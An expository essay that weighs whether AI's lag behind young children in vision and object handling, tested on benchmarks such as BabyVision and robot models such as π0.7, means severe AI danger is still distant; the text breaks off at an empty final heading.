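# The gap between AI and young children's abilities, and what it implies for when AI becomes dangerous

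## What the argument says and the terms it needs

"The gap" means the difference between what current AI systems and a typical child of a stated age can do or learn. A small child recognises objects, follows a conversation and handles unfamiliar things without formal teaching, and engineers have found those skills very hard to build. AI systems meanwhile play chess, prove theorems and write software, which most adults do badly or not at all.

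Some people take reassurance from the gap. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI lacks abilities that every young child has.
2. Programming and AI research need the same general intelligence, so they will be among the last tasks that machines take over.
3. Severe danger from AI, such as mass loss of life or people losing control of the systems they built, requires either the child's abilities or automated AI research.

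Severe danger, on this argument, is therefore not near.

### Where the premises come from

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to direct MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, makes much of the argument in his essays. Brooks (2017) described a scenario in which AI becomes better than people at AI research and then improves without them. He thought it remote because no program at the time could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class.

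A year later, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III, Hard Things Today* (2018), Brooks explained why he thought code was so difficult. He wrote that programmers use spatial models and simulate the world in their heads to work out what a program should do, and that people use a similar kind of simulation to work out what has gone wrong in a house. This connects premise 1 to premise 2, because if programming draws on an everyday understanding of the world that children are already acquiring, a machine without it will program poorly.

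Brooks backed this up with a small experiment. He took a one-line routine that reverses a list, replaced every meaningful name in it with a single letter, and sent it to two experienced colleagues. One ran test programs, which kept crashing, and guessed that the code stepped through a list. The other simulated it on paper and worked out that it reversed the list. Both found the code straightforward once the names were restored. Brooks concluded that much of the meaning of code is in names and comments that the computer ignores, and that every programmer would already be using an AI that could understand either version.

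Such tools now exist. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, granted "real progress" in coding assistants, though he called the field narrow. A year earlier, Wladawsky-Berger (2025), discussing Brooks's views, had relayed the judgement that AI was not about to eliminate coding as a job or replace scientists. Premise 2 is therefore already weaker for programming, and its defenders have to rely more on its claim about research.

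The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that the gap will close slowly, because premise 1 describes the present and the conclusion is about the future. Brooks does expect slow progress. In 2018 he predicted that no robot before 2050 would have any real idea of the existence of humans "in the way that a six year old understands humans", and he left that prediction standing in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* in July 2026.

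The evidence on premise 1 comes from tests of vision, handling objects, conversation and reasoning that both children and AI systems take, and from studies of how much experience each needs to learn. The evidence on premise 2 comes from expert forecasts of the order of automation and measurements of how much AI research AI already does. Assessing premise 3 means asking, for each danger, which abilities it requires. The conclusion needs all three premises. For example, if AI research can be automated early, there is a route to severe danger even if robots still cannot tie a shoelace.

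### Turing's child machine and Moravec's paradox

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed building a child-like machine at the start of AI research, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write a billion digits, even if they threw nothing away.

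Turing's shortcut was to write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The teacher would use rewards and punishments on a machine built to become more likely to repeat what it did shortly before a reward and less likely to repeat what it did shortly before a punishment. Turing saw that the pupil could learn no more this way than the number of rewards and punishments can convey, so the teacher would also need language. He did not think the pupil needed legs, or even eyes, and cited the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. He did not know whether to begin with something abstract such as chess or to give the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English as one teaches a child, and he recommended trying both.

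Early AI researchers put much of their effort into chess and similar problems, and did well at them but badly at perception and movement. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, while it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The observation that machines often struggle with skills small children find easy, but often do well at skills adults find hard, is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained it by evolution. Animals have been refining perception and movement for about a billion years, so people do these things superbly and without noticing. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and it feels hard because humans are still bad at it.

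The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for AI. Researchers instead remember the tasks that interest them and overlook the many that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Leaving those out creates a negative correlation by construction. Narayanan also points to computer vision, which was a standard example of the paradox until performance rose sharply around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that jump were largely in place before Moravec published his book.

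These objections seriously weaken the paradox as a law of progress. Premise 1 is unaffected, because it needs only the fact that particular things children do are hard for particular machines at a given date. The objections weaken the unstated assumption more, because the history of computer vision shows that a gap can stay wide for decades and then close in a few years.

The paradox is also hard to use in an argument for calm because, read as a forecast, it implies the opposite of premise 2. As Narayanan notes, machines would take over scientific research before they folded clothes. A defender of premise 2 therefore needs to explain why research is an exception. Narayanan, who rejects the paradox, offers a possible reason. Programs reason well in closed domains with fixed rules and quick feedback, but badly in open ones such as law or science, where reasoning depends on common sense and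 there is no automatic way to tell a good argument from a bad one. How far this applies to AI research is debatable, since some of the work can be checked quickly. Researchers can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error on unseen text, but they have no such test for which question is worth a year's work.

### Brooks's four goals

Brooks turned the comparison with children into a research programme. Years before he published the full list of goals, Spinney's *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*, a profile from Brooks's time as head of the MIT laboratory, described his ambitions as the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler. Brooks's *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* (2018) gives the full list, which has four entries.

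| Age | Ability | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Object recognition | Seeing that an unfamiliar chair is a chair; learning what a giraffe is from one picture or toy |
| 4 | Language understanding | Taking turns, following talk among several people, coping with strong accents and unfinished sentences |
| 6 | Manual dexterity | Tying shoelaces, eating with chopsticks, getting dressed, picking up a cat safely |
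| 8 | Social understanding | Knowing that someone who left the room will look for a toy where they last saw it |

Brooks meant each entry as a level of competence, a general ability that holds up in new situations. Performance is success on a particular task or test, which may or may not reflect competence. For example, a program that correctly labels thousands of photographs of chairs has performed well. A two-year-old can also recognise a chair that has the wrong number of legs, is made of a strange material, or is small enough for a doll, and can decide that a rock will do as a seat. The child connects what she sees with what it is for, so she can recognise chairs unlike any she has seen.

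People infer competence from performance because the inference usually works for other people. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old can play. The image-labelling systems of 2017 could produce the caption but answer neither question. Current models answer both easily, so Brooks's example is out of date, but his distinction still holds. Exam results mislead in the same way. In 1961 a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, beat MIT undergraduates on a first-year calculus exam but could do nothing else on the curriculum. The examiners had designed the exam for humans, and a human who does well on it usually knows a good deal else.

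That is why Brooks refused to turn the four goals into tests. He had watched Turing's conversation game decline into contests that crude chatbots won, and he thought competitions in general encourage groupthink and gaming the rules. He wanted informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age.

The drawback of this refusal is that a goal without a test has no pass mark, so a sceptic can always say that the latest success was mere performance, and nobody can show otherwise. To measure the gap, researchers have little choice but to give children and models the same tasks and compare the models' scores with a human baseline, the score of the people who took the same test. Brooks's warning is still useful when interpreting the results. A high score is stronger evidence of competence if the items are new to the model and if the score holds up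 under changes that would not trouble a child.

### How the models work

Most of the systems in these comparisons are language models or were developed from them. A language model is a large neural network made of many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. Developers train the network by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works backwards through the network and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The trained network gives a probability for every possible next piece of text.

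A second stage of training makes the network useful. Developers have it attempt tasks and reward the answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as code that runs correctly. Turing also proposed using rewards to teach machines. In use, the model receives a request, produces one piece of text, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed during this process, so whatever the model picks up in a conversation is lost afterwards unless a separate mechanism stores it. Developers can also connect a model to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and let it work through a long task in many steps.

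A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It typically cuts an image into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers, which is also how it represents words. Training on images together with text teaches it which patterns go with which descriptions. It learns about chairs from pictures and sentences, without any physical experience of them.

### The feedback loop in AI research

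Automation of AI research means that AI systems choose research questions, design and run experiments, and judge the results. A feedback loop arises when that work improves the AI that does it. Suppose a model finds a better way to train models. Developers use the method to build a successor that is better at finding training methods, and the cycle repeats. The cycle speeds up only if each round improves the AI by more than enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems, and experiments still take time and computer chips.

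In 2018, Brooks pictured self-improvement a little differently, as a machine reading and rewriting its own source code. Most of a current model's abilities come from its weights, which no programmer wrote, so improvement comes mainly from better methods for training the next model. Brooks rightly insisted that not every headline about self-improvement describes a loop. In one case from that period, "learning software" that supposedly wrote learning software was a network that adjusted the size and layout of another network, within a fixed procedure that people had written.

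### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI isn't like a child" can mean that AI cannot do what a child does, that it does not learn as a child does, or that it does not make the errors a child makes. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and only the first is premise 1.

Brooks defined his own goals by what a system can do. He allowed that engineers might reach them by methods very different from a child's, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

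The giraffe example is partly about data efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience or training data. A two-year-old needs to see only one giraffe, while a model may need a great many. A machine with poor data efficiency needs more data to learn each new ability, and it could fail to learn at all where examples are scarce, which may include the frontier of research. But needing more examples does not show that the finished system lacks the ability. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) also points out that every animal has to learn for itself, while developers can train one machine and copy the result to any number of others.

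An AI system may make errors that no child would make and still equal or beat people on average. Brooks described a vision system for cars that mistook a stop sign for a 45-mile-per-hour limit sign after someone stuck a few strips of black and white tape on it. No child who knows stop signs would make that mistake, because the child would still see a red sign. Yet a system that made only childlike mistakes might be much less capable. Strange errors matter mainly for trust, because people predict each other's mistakes from knowing how people go wrong, and those predictions can fail without warning when applied to a machine.

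## Visual tests that young children pass

In January 2026, *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) reported that most leading vision-language models did worse than the average three-year-old on a short set of picture puzzles. This was some of the best evidence for premise 1 at the time. By August, the best score on the full test had risen from about half to more than four fifths, so the January figures can no longer be used to support premise 1.

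### What BabyVision tests

BabyVision has 388 questions, each about a different image. They come in 22 types, which Chen and colleagues grouped into four domains.

| Domain | Types | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained discrimination | 8 | Finding the shadow that matches a figure | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Visual tracking | 5 | Following a line through crossings | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
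| Spatial perception | 5 | Counting stacked blocks, including hidden ones | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Visual pattern recognition | 4 | Continuing a series of rotations | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| Whole test | 22 | | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The designers wanted the tests to rely on language as little as possible, because a model can often answer a question about a picture from general knowledge. In earlier work they cite, a model scored 42.9% on a college-level picture exam without seeing any of the pictures.

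They took their question types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, and picked about 100 example images. They then searched the internet for similar images, which gave them about 4,000 candidates, and removed those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each remaining image, and two experts independently checked that the answer followed from what was visible. The researchers dropped questions the experts could not agree on.

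The test still involves some language, because the model has to read a question of about 26 words. Blind guessing would earn roughly 9% on the whole test if all the multiple-choice questions, which make up about a third of it, had four options. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's model in the comparison, scored 14.2%, not far above that. The best model with downloadable weights scored 22.2%.

### What the children took

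Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered all 388 questions. The children answered only 20 of them, a selection called BabyVision-Mini that fits into a 45-minute lesson. Twenty children took it at each of four ages (3, 6, 10 and 12), all from one school.

Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old on these 20 questions. Only Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview consistently outscored the three-year-olds, and it trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points.

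A 20-point gap on a 20-question test is a difference of four questions. If the questions are treated as a random sample of similar ones the designers could have chosen, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. Giving children and models the same questions removes some of this noise, but a different selection could still have changed the gap noticeably. The finding that six-year-olds beat every model tested in January is plausible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The paper's abstract also compares Gemini's 49.7% with the six-year-olds' score, although Gemini's score comes from the full test, which no child took.

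Chen and colleagues describe BabyVision's tasks as ones that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, but their results suggest that it tests visual skills that develop over the whole of childhood. If Gemini beat the three-year-olds and lost to the six-year-olds by 20 points, then the three-year-olds trailed them by more than 20. Some types of question are hard even for adults, who got only 77.8% of the questions about unfolded cubes right.

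### How a model loses a line

One puzzle shows a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core. A winding line joins each item to one of three coloured bins, and the lines cross. The cup belongs in the blue bin, the newspaper in the yellow and the core in the green.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview first described the cup's line as going left, curving down around the outside, running along the bottom and rising to the green bin. It then described a path from the apple core to the blue bin. Both matches were wrong because the model had swapped the two lines somewhere among the crossings. It matched the newspaper to the remaining bin without tracing the newspaper's line, and that match happened to be right.

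A description such as "curves down" can fit more than one of the lines leaving a crossing. To stay on the right line, the solver needs its exact position and direction just before the crossing, which the description leaves out, so each crossing is another chance to switch to the wrong line. People don't have this problem because they see a smoothly continuing curve as one thing and follow it through the crossing without describing it.

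Chen and colleagues call this the verbalization bottleneck. They propose that a model turns the image into something like language before it reasons, and loses whatever language expresses badly. It would keep "a red car on a road" but lose the precise bend of an edge. They explain the failures at block counting in the same way, because it is hard to count the blocks in a stack from a verbal summary of it. The best model got 20.5% of those questions right, and the adults got all of them.

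The detail could also disappear earlier, when the model cuts the image into patches. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *KidVis* that this step breaks up continuous lines. A model that lost the line at this stage would fail however well it reasoned afterwards.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a small model on 1,400 similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on BabyVision rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on visual tracking fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They think this kind of training works mainly by encouraging longer written reasoning. That would help least with images that are hard to describe in words, so the result fits the verbal account.

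The other experiment fits this explanation less well. For it, 280 of the questions were adapted for image generators, which had to draw the answer on the picture instead of stating it. If putting answers into words were the only problem, drawing should have helped a good deal. The best generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3% right, and none of the three generators solved any of the mazes or line-connecting puzzles. The marking was strict, because a drawn path had to match the correct route, so these scores aren't directly comparable with those from the main test. Still, the generators could draw paths but couldn't find the correct ones, so they have some problem other than putting answers into words.

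### How far the scores had moved by August 2026

Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026. The release table, which Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026) reprints, has BabyVision scores for it and for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Qwen's model card (a page of technical details and results) for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B has BabyVision scores for that model. Both sources give each model two scores, one without and one with a code interpreter, a tool that lets a model write a program, run it and read the output.

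| Model | Developer | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28.4% | 81.2% |

In about seven months, the best score without tools rose from 49.7% to 82.0%. With tools, the best models came within a few points of the adults' score of 94.1%.

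The code interpreter column helps explain why the models failed. A program can enlarge one corner of an image, compare two shapes pixel by pixel, or follow a line without describing it. Claude Fable 5 more than doubled its score this way. It must have understood most of the puzzles to write programs that solved them, so its weakness was in extracting detail from the image. This supports the idea that information is lost between the picture and the reasoning, though it does not show whether the loss happens in the patches or in the words. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only about 12 points from the tool, so having it is not enough.

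A score with tools should count as evidence for Premise 1, which is about what AI systems can do, because developers routinely supply models with code interpreters. It probably should not count when judging whether a robot could reach towards a moving cat, because writing and running a program each time it looked would take too long.

Neither tools nor model size explains the rise in the first column. Without a code interpreter, Qwen3.6-27B scored 28.9%, while its successor Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same number of weights, scored 65.7%. Alibaba built the newer model on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which came before both. Chen and colleagues had expected that progress would probably need new architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning, but a large part of the gap closed without one, in models that still answer in text.

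That leaves training, about which little is public. Alibaba (2026) credits the general improvement of Qwen3.8-Max to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in more environments and with more computing power. According to the release notes, the model checks its own intermediate work and corrects mistakes, such as an upside-down television in a scene it has built. Such practice could well improve a model's vision, but Alibaba does not connect it to BabyVision. The company has not disclosed its training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI.

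Developers may have trained their models on puzzles much like these. Chen and colleagues published their questions in January, and puzzles of the same types are easy to collect. In that case the gain might be narrow, with competence improving less than performance. Other results in the Alibaba table suggest a broader improvement. On VLMsAreBiased, which uses pictures that conflict with what a model has learned to expect, Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.3%, up from 36.6% for the company's earlier Qwen3.7-Plus. On VisFactor, another test of basic visual skills, the score rose from 42.8% to 60.8%. But no model in the table scored above 62.8% on VisFactor, so a model can do very well on BabyVision and still miss many questions on a related test.

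### Whether models have caught up with the children

The August scores can't be compared with the children's, because the August scores come from the full test and the children took the 20-question version. Only the adults' results are comparable. Qwen3.8-Max scored 12 points below the adults without tools and about 3 points below them with tools.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 points on the short version, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 32 points more than Gemini on the full test. If a similar improvement carries over to the short version, Qwen3.8-Max would outscore the six-year-olds. I think it probably would, but I'm not confident, because the short version has only 20 questions and a few hard ones could decide the result. Running the newer models on those questions would be cheap and would settle it.

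The same table bears on premise 2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 28.4% on BabyVision without tools and Qwen3.8-Max scored 82.0%, yet Opus was slightly ahead on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, with 69.2% against 67.7%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest programming score of the group, 80.0%, and one of the lowest vision scores. AI systems do not seem to need to be good at the visual puzzles that children solve in order to write code well, even if, as Brooks thought, human programmers rely on spatial models in their heads.

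### Other tests with children as the yardstick

KidVis, the test by Wang and colleagues, has ten tasks of 50 multiple-choice questions each. The tasks include tracing tangled lines, finding numbers in order in a scrambled grid, fitting jigsaw pieces and counting body parts on altered animals. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest of the 20 models at 67.3%, while children aged six to seven averaged 95.3%. Tracking was again the weak point, with GPT-5 scoring 48.0% and the children 95.8%.

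The children's average comes from three children. If each answered every question, there were 1,500 answers, so luck on individual questions hardly matters, but the three may not have been typical. One of the tasks is reading a clock face, which many children of that age are still learning, so near-perfect scorers may have been ahead of their classmates. Even so, typical children would have to do far worse than these three to erase a gap of 28 points. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.2, which scored 34.4% on BabyVision. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 65.5% on that test, and a similar rise on KidVis would remove most or all of the gap.

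*Easy for Children, Hard for AI* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on ChildBench, a set of 5,346 questions on counting, tracking, spatial reasoning and similar skills. Five-year-olds got 96% right, compared with 52.0% for the best model with 7 billion weights, after extra training. Qwen3.8-Max has about 340 times as many weights. The larger systems tested, such as GPT-4o, are also from an older generation. The results are good evidence that small models of that period were poor at these visual tasks, but they provide very little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

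*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating competence from performance, though no children took the test. A program generates all 6,000 images, so a model cannot have seen them before, and varies their difficulty in 20 steps, for instance by adding shapes. The better models were often nearly perfect on the simplest images but got rapidly worse as the images became more crowded, whereas a child who can find the circle among three shapes does not usually need new lessons to find it among fifteen. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion weights, averaged 66.9%. It counted circles without error but scored only 16.5% on a task about overlapping shapes. People did very well throughout. Extra training on these tasks raised one model's score considerably, but little of the gain carried over to other visual tests.

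### Recognising a new object by its use

None of these tests measures what Brooks had in mind for his two-year-old, who can see that an unfamiliar object is a chair because it is something to sit on. To isolate sight, BabyVision and KidVis leave out most of the knowledge about what things are and what people do with them, which a child needs to accept a rock as a seat. A model could therefore trace lines and solve mazes correctly but fail to recognise unusual chairs, or the reverse.

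The altered animals in KidVis come closest to Brooks's example of a child seeing a chair with the wrong number of legs. The child recognizes the chair and could also notice that something is wrong with it. When models were shown a cat with five legs, they often answered that it had four, because they relied on what they knew about cats. They recognized the animal but missed the extra leg. This is nearly the opposite of the weakness Brooks saw in the image-labelling systems of 2017, which could name things but knew nothing more about them.

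A test of Brooks's goal would use objects that are new to the model and vary in material, size and setting. The model would have to say what each object could be used for. Some objects would look like chairs but would collapse if a person sat on them. Young children could take the same test by pointing or by choosing something for a doll to sit on.

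## Picking up and using objects

By late 2026 robots could fold shirts, peel vegetables and tidy unfamiliar kitchens, but they still failed much more often than a child would. The evidence for Premise 1 is therefore stronger for handling objects than for visual puzzles.

In the essay that set out his four goals, Brooks wrote that a six-year-old can look at an unfamiliar object and judge whether to lift it with one hand, two hands, or both arms braced against her chest or stomach, or whether she can't lift it at all. Her fingers form the grasp she has chosen while she is still reaching. She can also tie laces, use chopsticks, turn on taps, write legibly, fold clothes, dress a doll and, with a little instruction, cut vegetables. Brooks wrote in 2018 that no robot could do any of this in a new place with unfamiliar objects. His claim was about competence, so a robot that had practised on one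 shoe in one laboratory would not have refuted it.

### Why hands are hard to build and train

Much of the difficulty in handling objects comes from the need for touch. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took her seven seconds. In a second film, her fingertips were numb. She could still see the matches and feel the rest of her hand, but she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) uses these films to argue that cameras cannot replace the sense of touch in the fingertips. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Other nerve endings detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten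 their grip in time.

A human-like hand also has many joints for a controller to coordinate. Engineers have built plenty of these hands, but according to Brooks nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most robots instead use a parallel-jaw gripper, a design from the 1960s with two fingers that slide together and apart. It is much easier to control, but it cannot turn a match round by rolling it between its fingertips.

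Soft materials add another problem. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, points out that a wooden block rests on one of six sides, while a towel can bunch up in countless ways. Every tug gives the towel a new shape, and no programmer can list them all.

Machines could learn to handle objects from examples, but few examples exist. Developers trained language models on text that people had already written. People have also been recording sound and pictures for more than a century, and Brooks argues that the engineering behind those recordings helped computers learn to recognise speech and label images. But nobody has a standard way to store, send or play back touch. Even data on movement alone is expensive to collect, because a robot has to make each movement in real time, usually with a person controlling it.

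### How developers train a robot model

The results below come from vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions, as vision-language models do, but produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one built by Physical Intelligence, an American company that wants a single model to control any robot.

Training starts from Gemma 3, a Google vision-language model with 4 billion weights. Human operators steer robots through household tasks by remote control while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The model learns to predict the commands from the images, the joint positions and a written instruction, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. On most of the company's robots, it predicts one second of movement at a time, divided into 50 steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps, and then the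 model predicts again from new images.

Demonstrations vary in quality. If one operator folds a shirt neatly and another rushes, a model that imitates both may learn an average that works badly. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled their recordings with the time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they always ask it for quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels also let them train on failed attempts and on recordings of robots running earlier models. When they added lower-quality recordings of laundry folding, the model trained with labels kept improving, while a version trained without them sometimes got worse.

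A separate image generator draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The instruction "open the fridge door" leaves out how to hold the handle, but the picture can show it.

Many developers also use simulation, where a robot can practise for simulated years in a few days. This works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because simulators reproduce friction and crumpled cloth only roughly, and skills learned there may fail on real objects. Ai and colleagues trained on recordings from real robots, first-person videos of people doing chores, and images and text from the web. They do not list simulation among their training data.

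### Results in unfamiliar homes

In April 2025 Physical Intelligence released an earlier model, π0.5, which could clean kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, though the company called it "far from perfect". According to rayansmalik in *Startups to Join*, it completed about 80% of its tasks in such homes, although only 2.4% of its training data came from mobile robots working in homes. Much of its skill must have carried over from other settings.

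Later that year Holson proposed a "Robot Olympics" of fifteen chores that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. The chores fell into five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. By December Physical Intelligence had completed the gold task in three categories and the silver in the other two. The company said that the other two gold tasks were physically impossible for its robot, though a small metal tool would have made one of them feasible. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new recordings. But the company trained its model separately for these tasks and admitted that the results were often inconsistent, so the successes are weak evidence of general, reliable skill.

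The π0.7 model of April 2026 came closer to competence. Without extra training for each chore, it roughly matched specialist versions at folding laundry, making espresso, slicing courgettes and peeling vegetables. Ai and colleagues also gave it sequences of three to six instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, and it did much better than the company's earlier models. It could follow "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", which requires some grasp of what things are for. It also mostly succeeded when told to put the dishes in the rubbish and the rubbish in the dish bin, the reverse of every recording it had learned from.

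Its success rate was often above 90% on tasks from its training data. On new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, the rate was between 60% and 80%. The chance of failure grows with the number of steps in a chore. If each of five steps independently succeeds 70% of the time, the robot completes all five about one time in six.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, on which they had never recorded laundry folding. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of controlling robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first tried the same task on the same arms. The model also changed its technique on these arms, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the smaller robots tilt the gripper.

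This baseline understates human ability, because the operators were controlling unfamiliar robot arms with two-fingered grippers. With their own hands, they would almost never fail to fold a T-shirt. Their scores suggest that part of the remaining gap comes from the equipment, since even people fail one time in five when they use it without practice.

### How much help the robots needed

A robot's attempts to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer show how much people still contribute. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task when given only a general instruction. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, such as opening the fryer and picking up the potato. The team then trained a second model on transcripts of that coaching so that it could give the instructions. With this model, the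 robot worked alone about as well as it had with a human coach, and nobody had to record any new movements.

The wording of a robot's instructions matters a great deal. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher at the company recalled an early air fryer test in which the success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour of rewriting the instructions. A six-year-old might also need the steps explained, but wouldn't need someone to spend half an hour rewording them.

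The task also wasn't entirely new. After a long search, the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related examples in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much training data, they can't be certain which tasks the model has never seen. They argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is entirely new or a new combination of things the model has already learned. That is true for a user whose kitchen is unfamiliar to the robot, as long as what the model has learned covers what the kitchen requires.

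Commercial use began with narrower jobs. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), a robot running the earlier π0.6 model at a laundry worked without human help 92% of the time, so it needed help for about five minutes in every hour. Another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. A customer's account published by Physical Intelligence mentions a remote team that steps in when its robots get stuck. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside users upload their own recordings and adapt its models to their robots, so it evidently expects many new jobs will still need new data.

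Almost all these figures come from a company that sells the models and chose the tasks. They are good evidence that robots can do these things, but weaker evidence of how often they would succeed in a randomly chosen home.

### Brooks's view and the case for scaling

In January 2026 Brooks repeated his prediction that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he said it could improve a lot and still be pathetic. He saw real progress in suction grippers, which have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, but very little in jointed hands. In July he still estimated that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and still hoped they would be by 2040. He called the homes in humanoid demonstrations "movie sets", with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

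He is even more critical of humanoids that walk. They keep their balance by driving their motors hard, so a falling robot can swing a metal limb with great force. He estimates that doubling a robot's size multiplies the energy involved by eight, and he advises staying three metres away from a full-sized one. This objection does not apply to π0.7, which controls arms on fixed stands or mobile bases.

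Brooks has two main objections to how robots are currently trained for dexterity. First, video and remote control capture movement but leave out most of the forces and nearly all the touch. Second, developers train robots to go straight from sensor readings to the next action, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by feel. π0.7 partly addresses the second objection, because one model chooses the next step, another generates an image of the result and a third moves the arms. It does not address the first, because its inputs are camera images and joint positions, with no sense of touch in the fingertips.

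Some people expect robots to improve as language models did, with a large and varied enough collection of examples making up for much of what each example lacks. In 2024 Physical Intelligence presented its first model as a first step toward a general model for physical skill, comparable to a language model for text. Ai and colleagues tested the importance of variety by removing a fifth of their robot data. Removing the most varied fifth made the model much worse at new tasks than removing a random fifth did. Videos of people may also ease the shortage of robot recordings. Adding them roughly doubled performance on a set of tasks shown only in the videos, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

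The best precedent for this view comes from Brooks himself, who admits that he and other researchers expected machines to need experience of the real world before they could handle language. Language models succeeded without any. Touch might likewise prove unnecessary for manipulating objects. A reader of his essay pointed out that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and find the right object by feel.

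The shirt-folding results do not settle this disagreement, because folding hardly needs touch. Holson had already noted that a robot can fold a towel by pinching and pulling, that it can see whether its grip is good, and that an error of one to three centimetres doesn't matter. Lighting a match or finding a key in a pocket would be a better test. If robots without touch sensors learned to do these from more data, Brooks would be wrong that dexterity requires touch sensing.

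Brooks could still be right about how long robots will take to spread. He notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that he first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987, and that the leading American service is now licensed for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco. That history concerns how many robots people will own, but Premise 1 depends on what the best robot can do.

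### The six-year-old's list in late 2026

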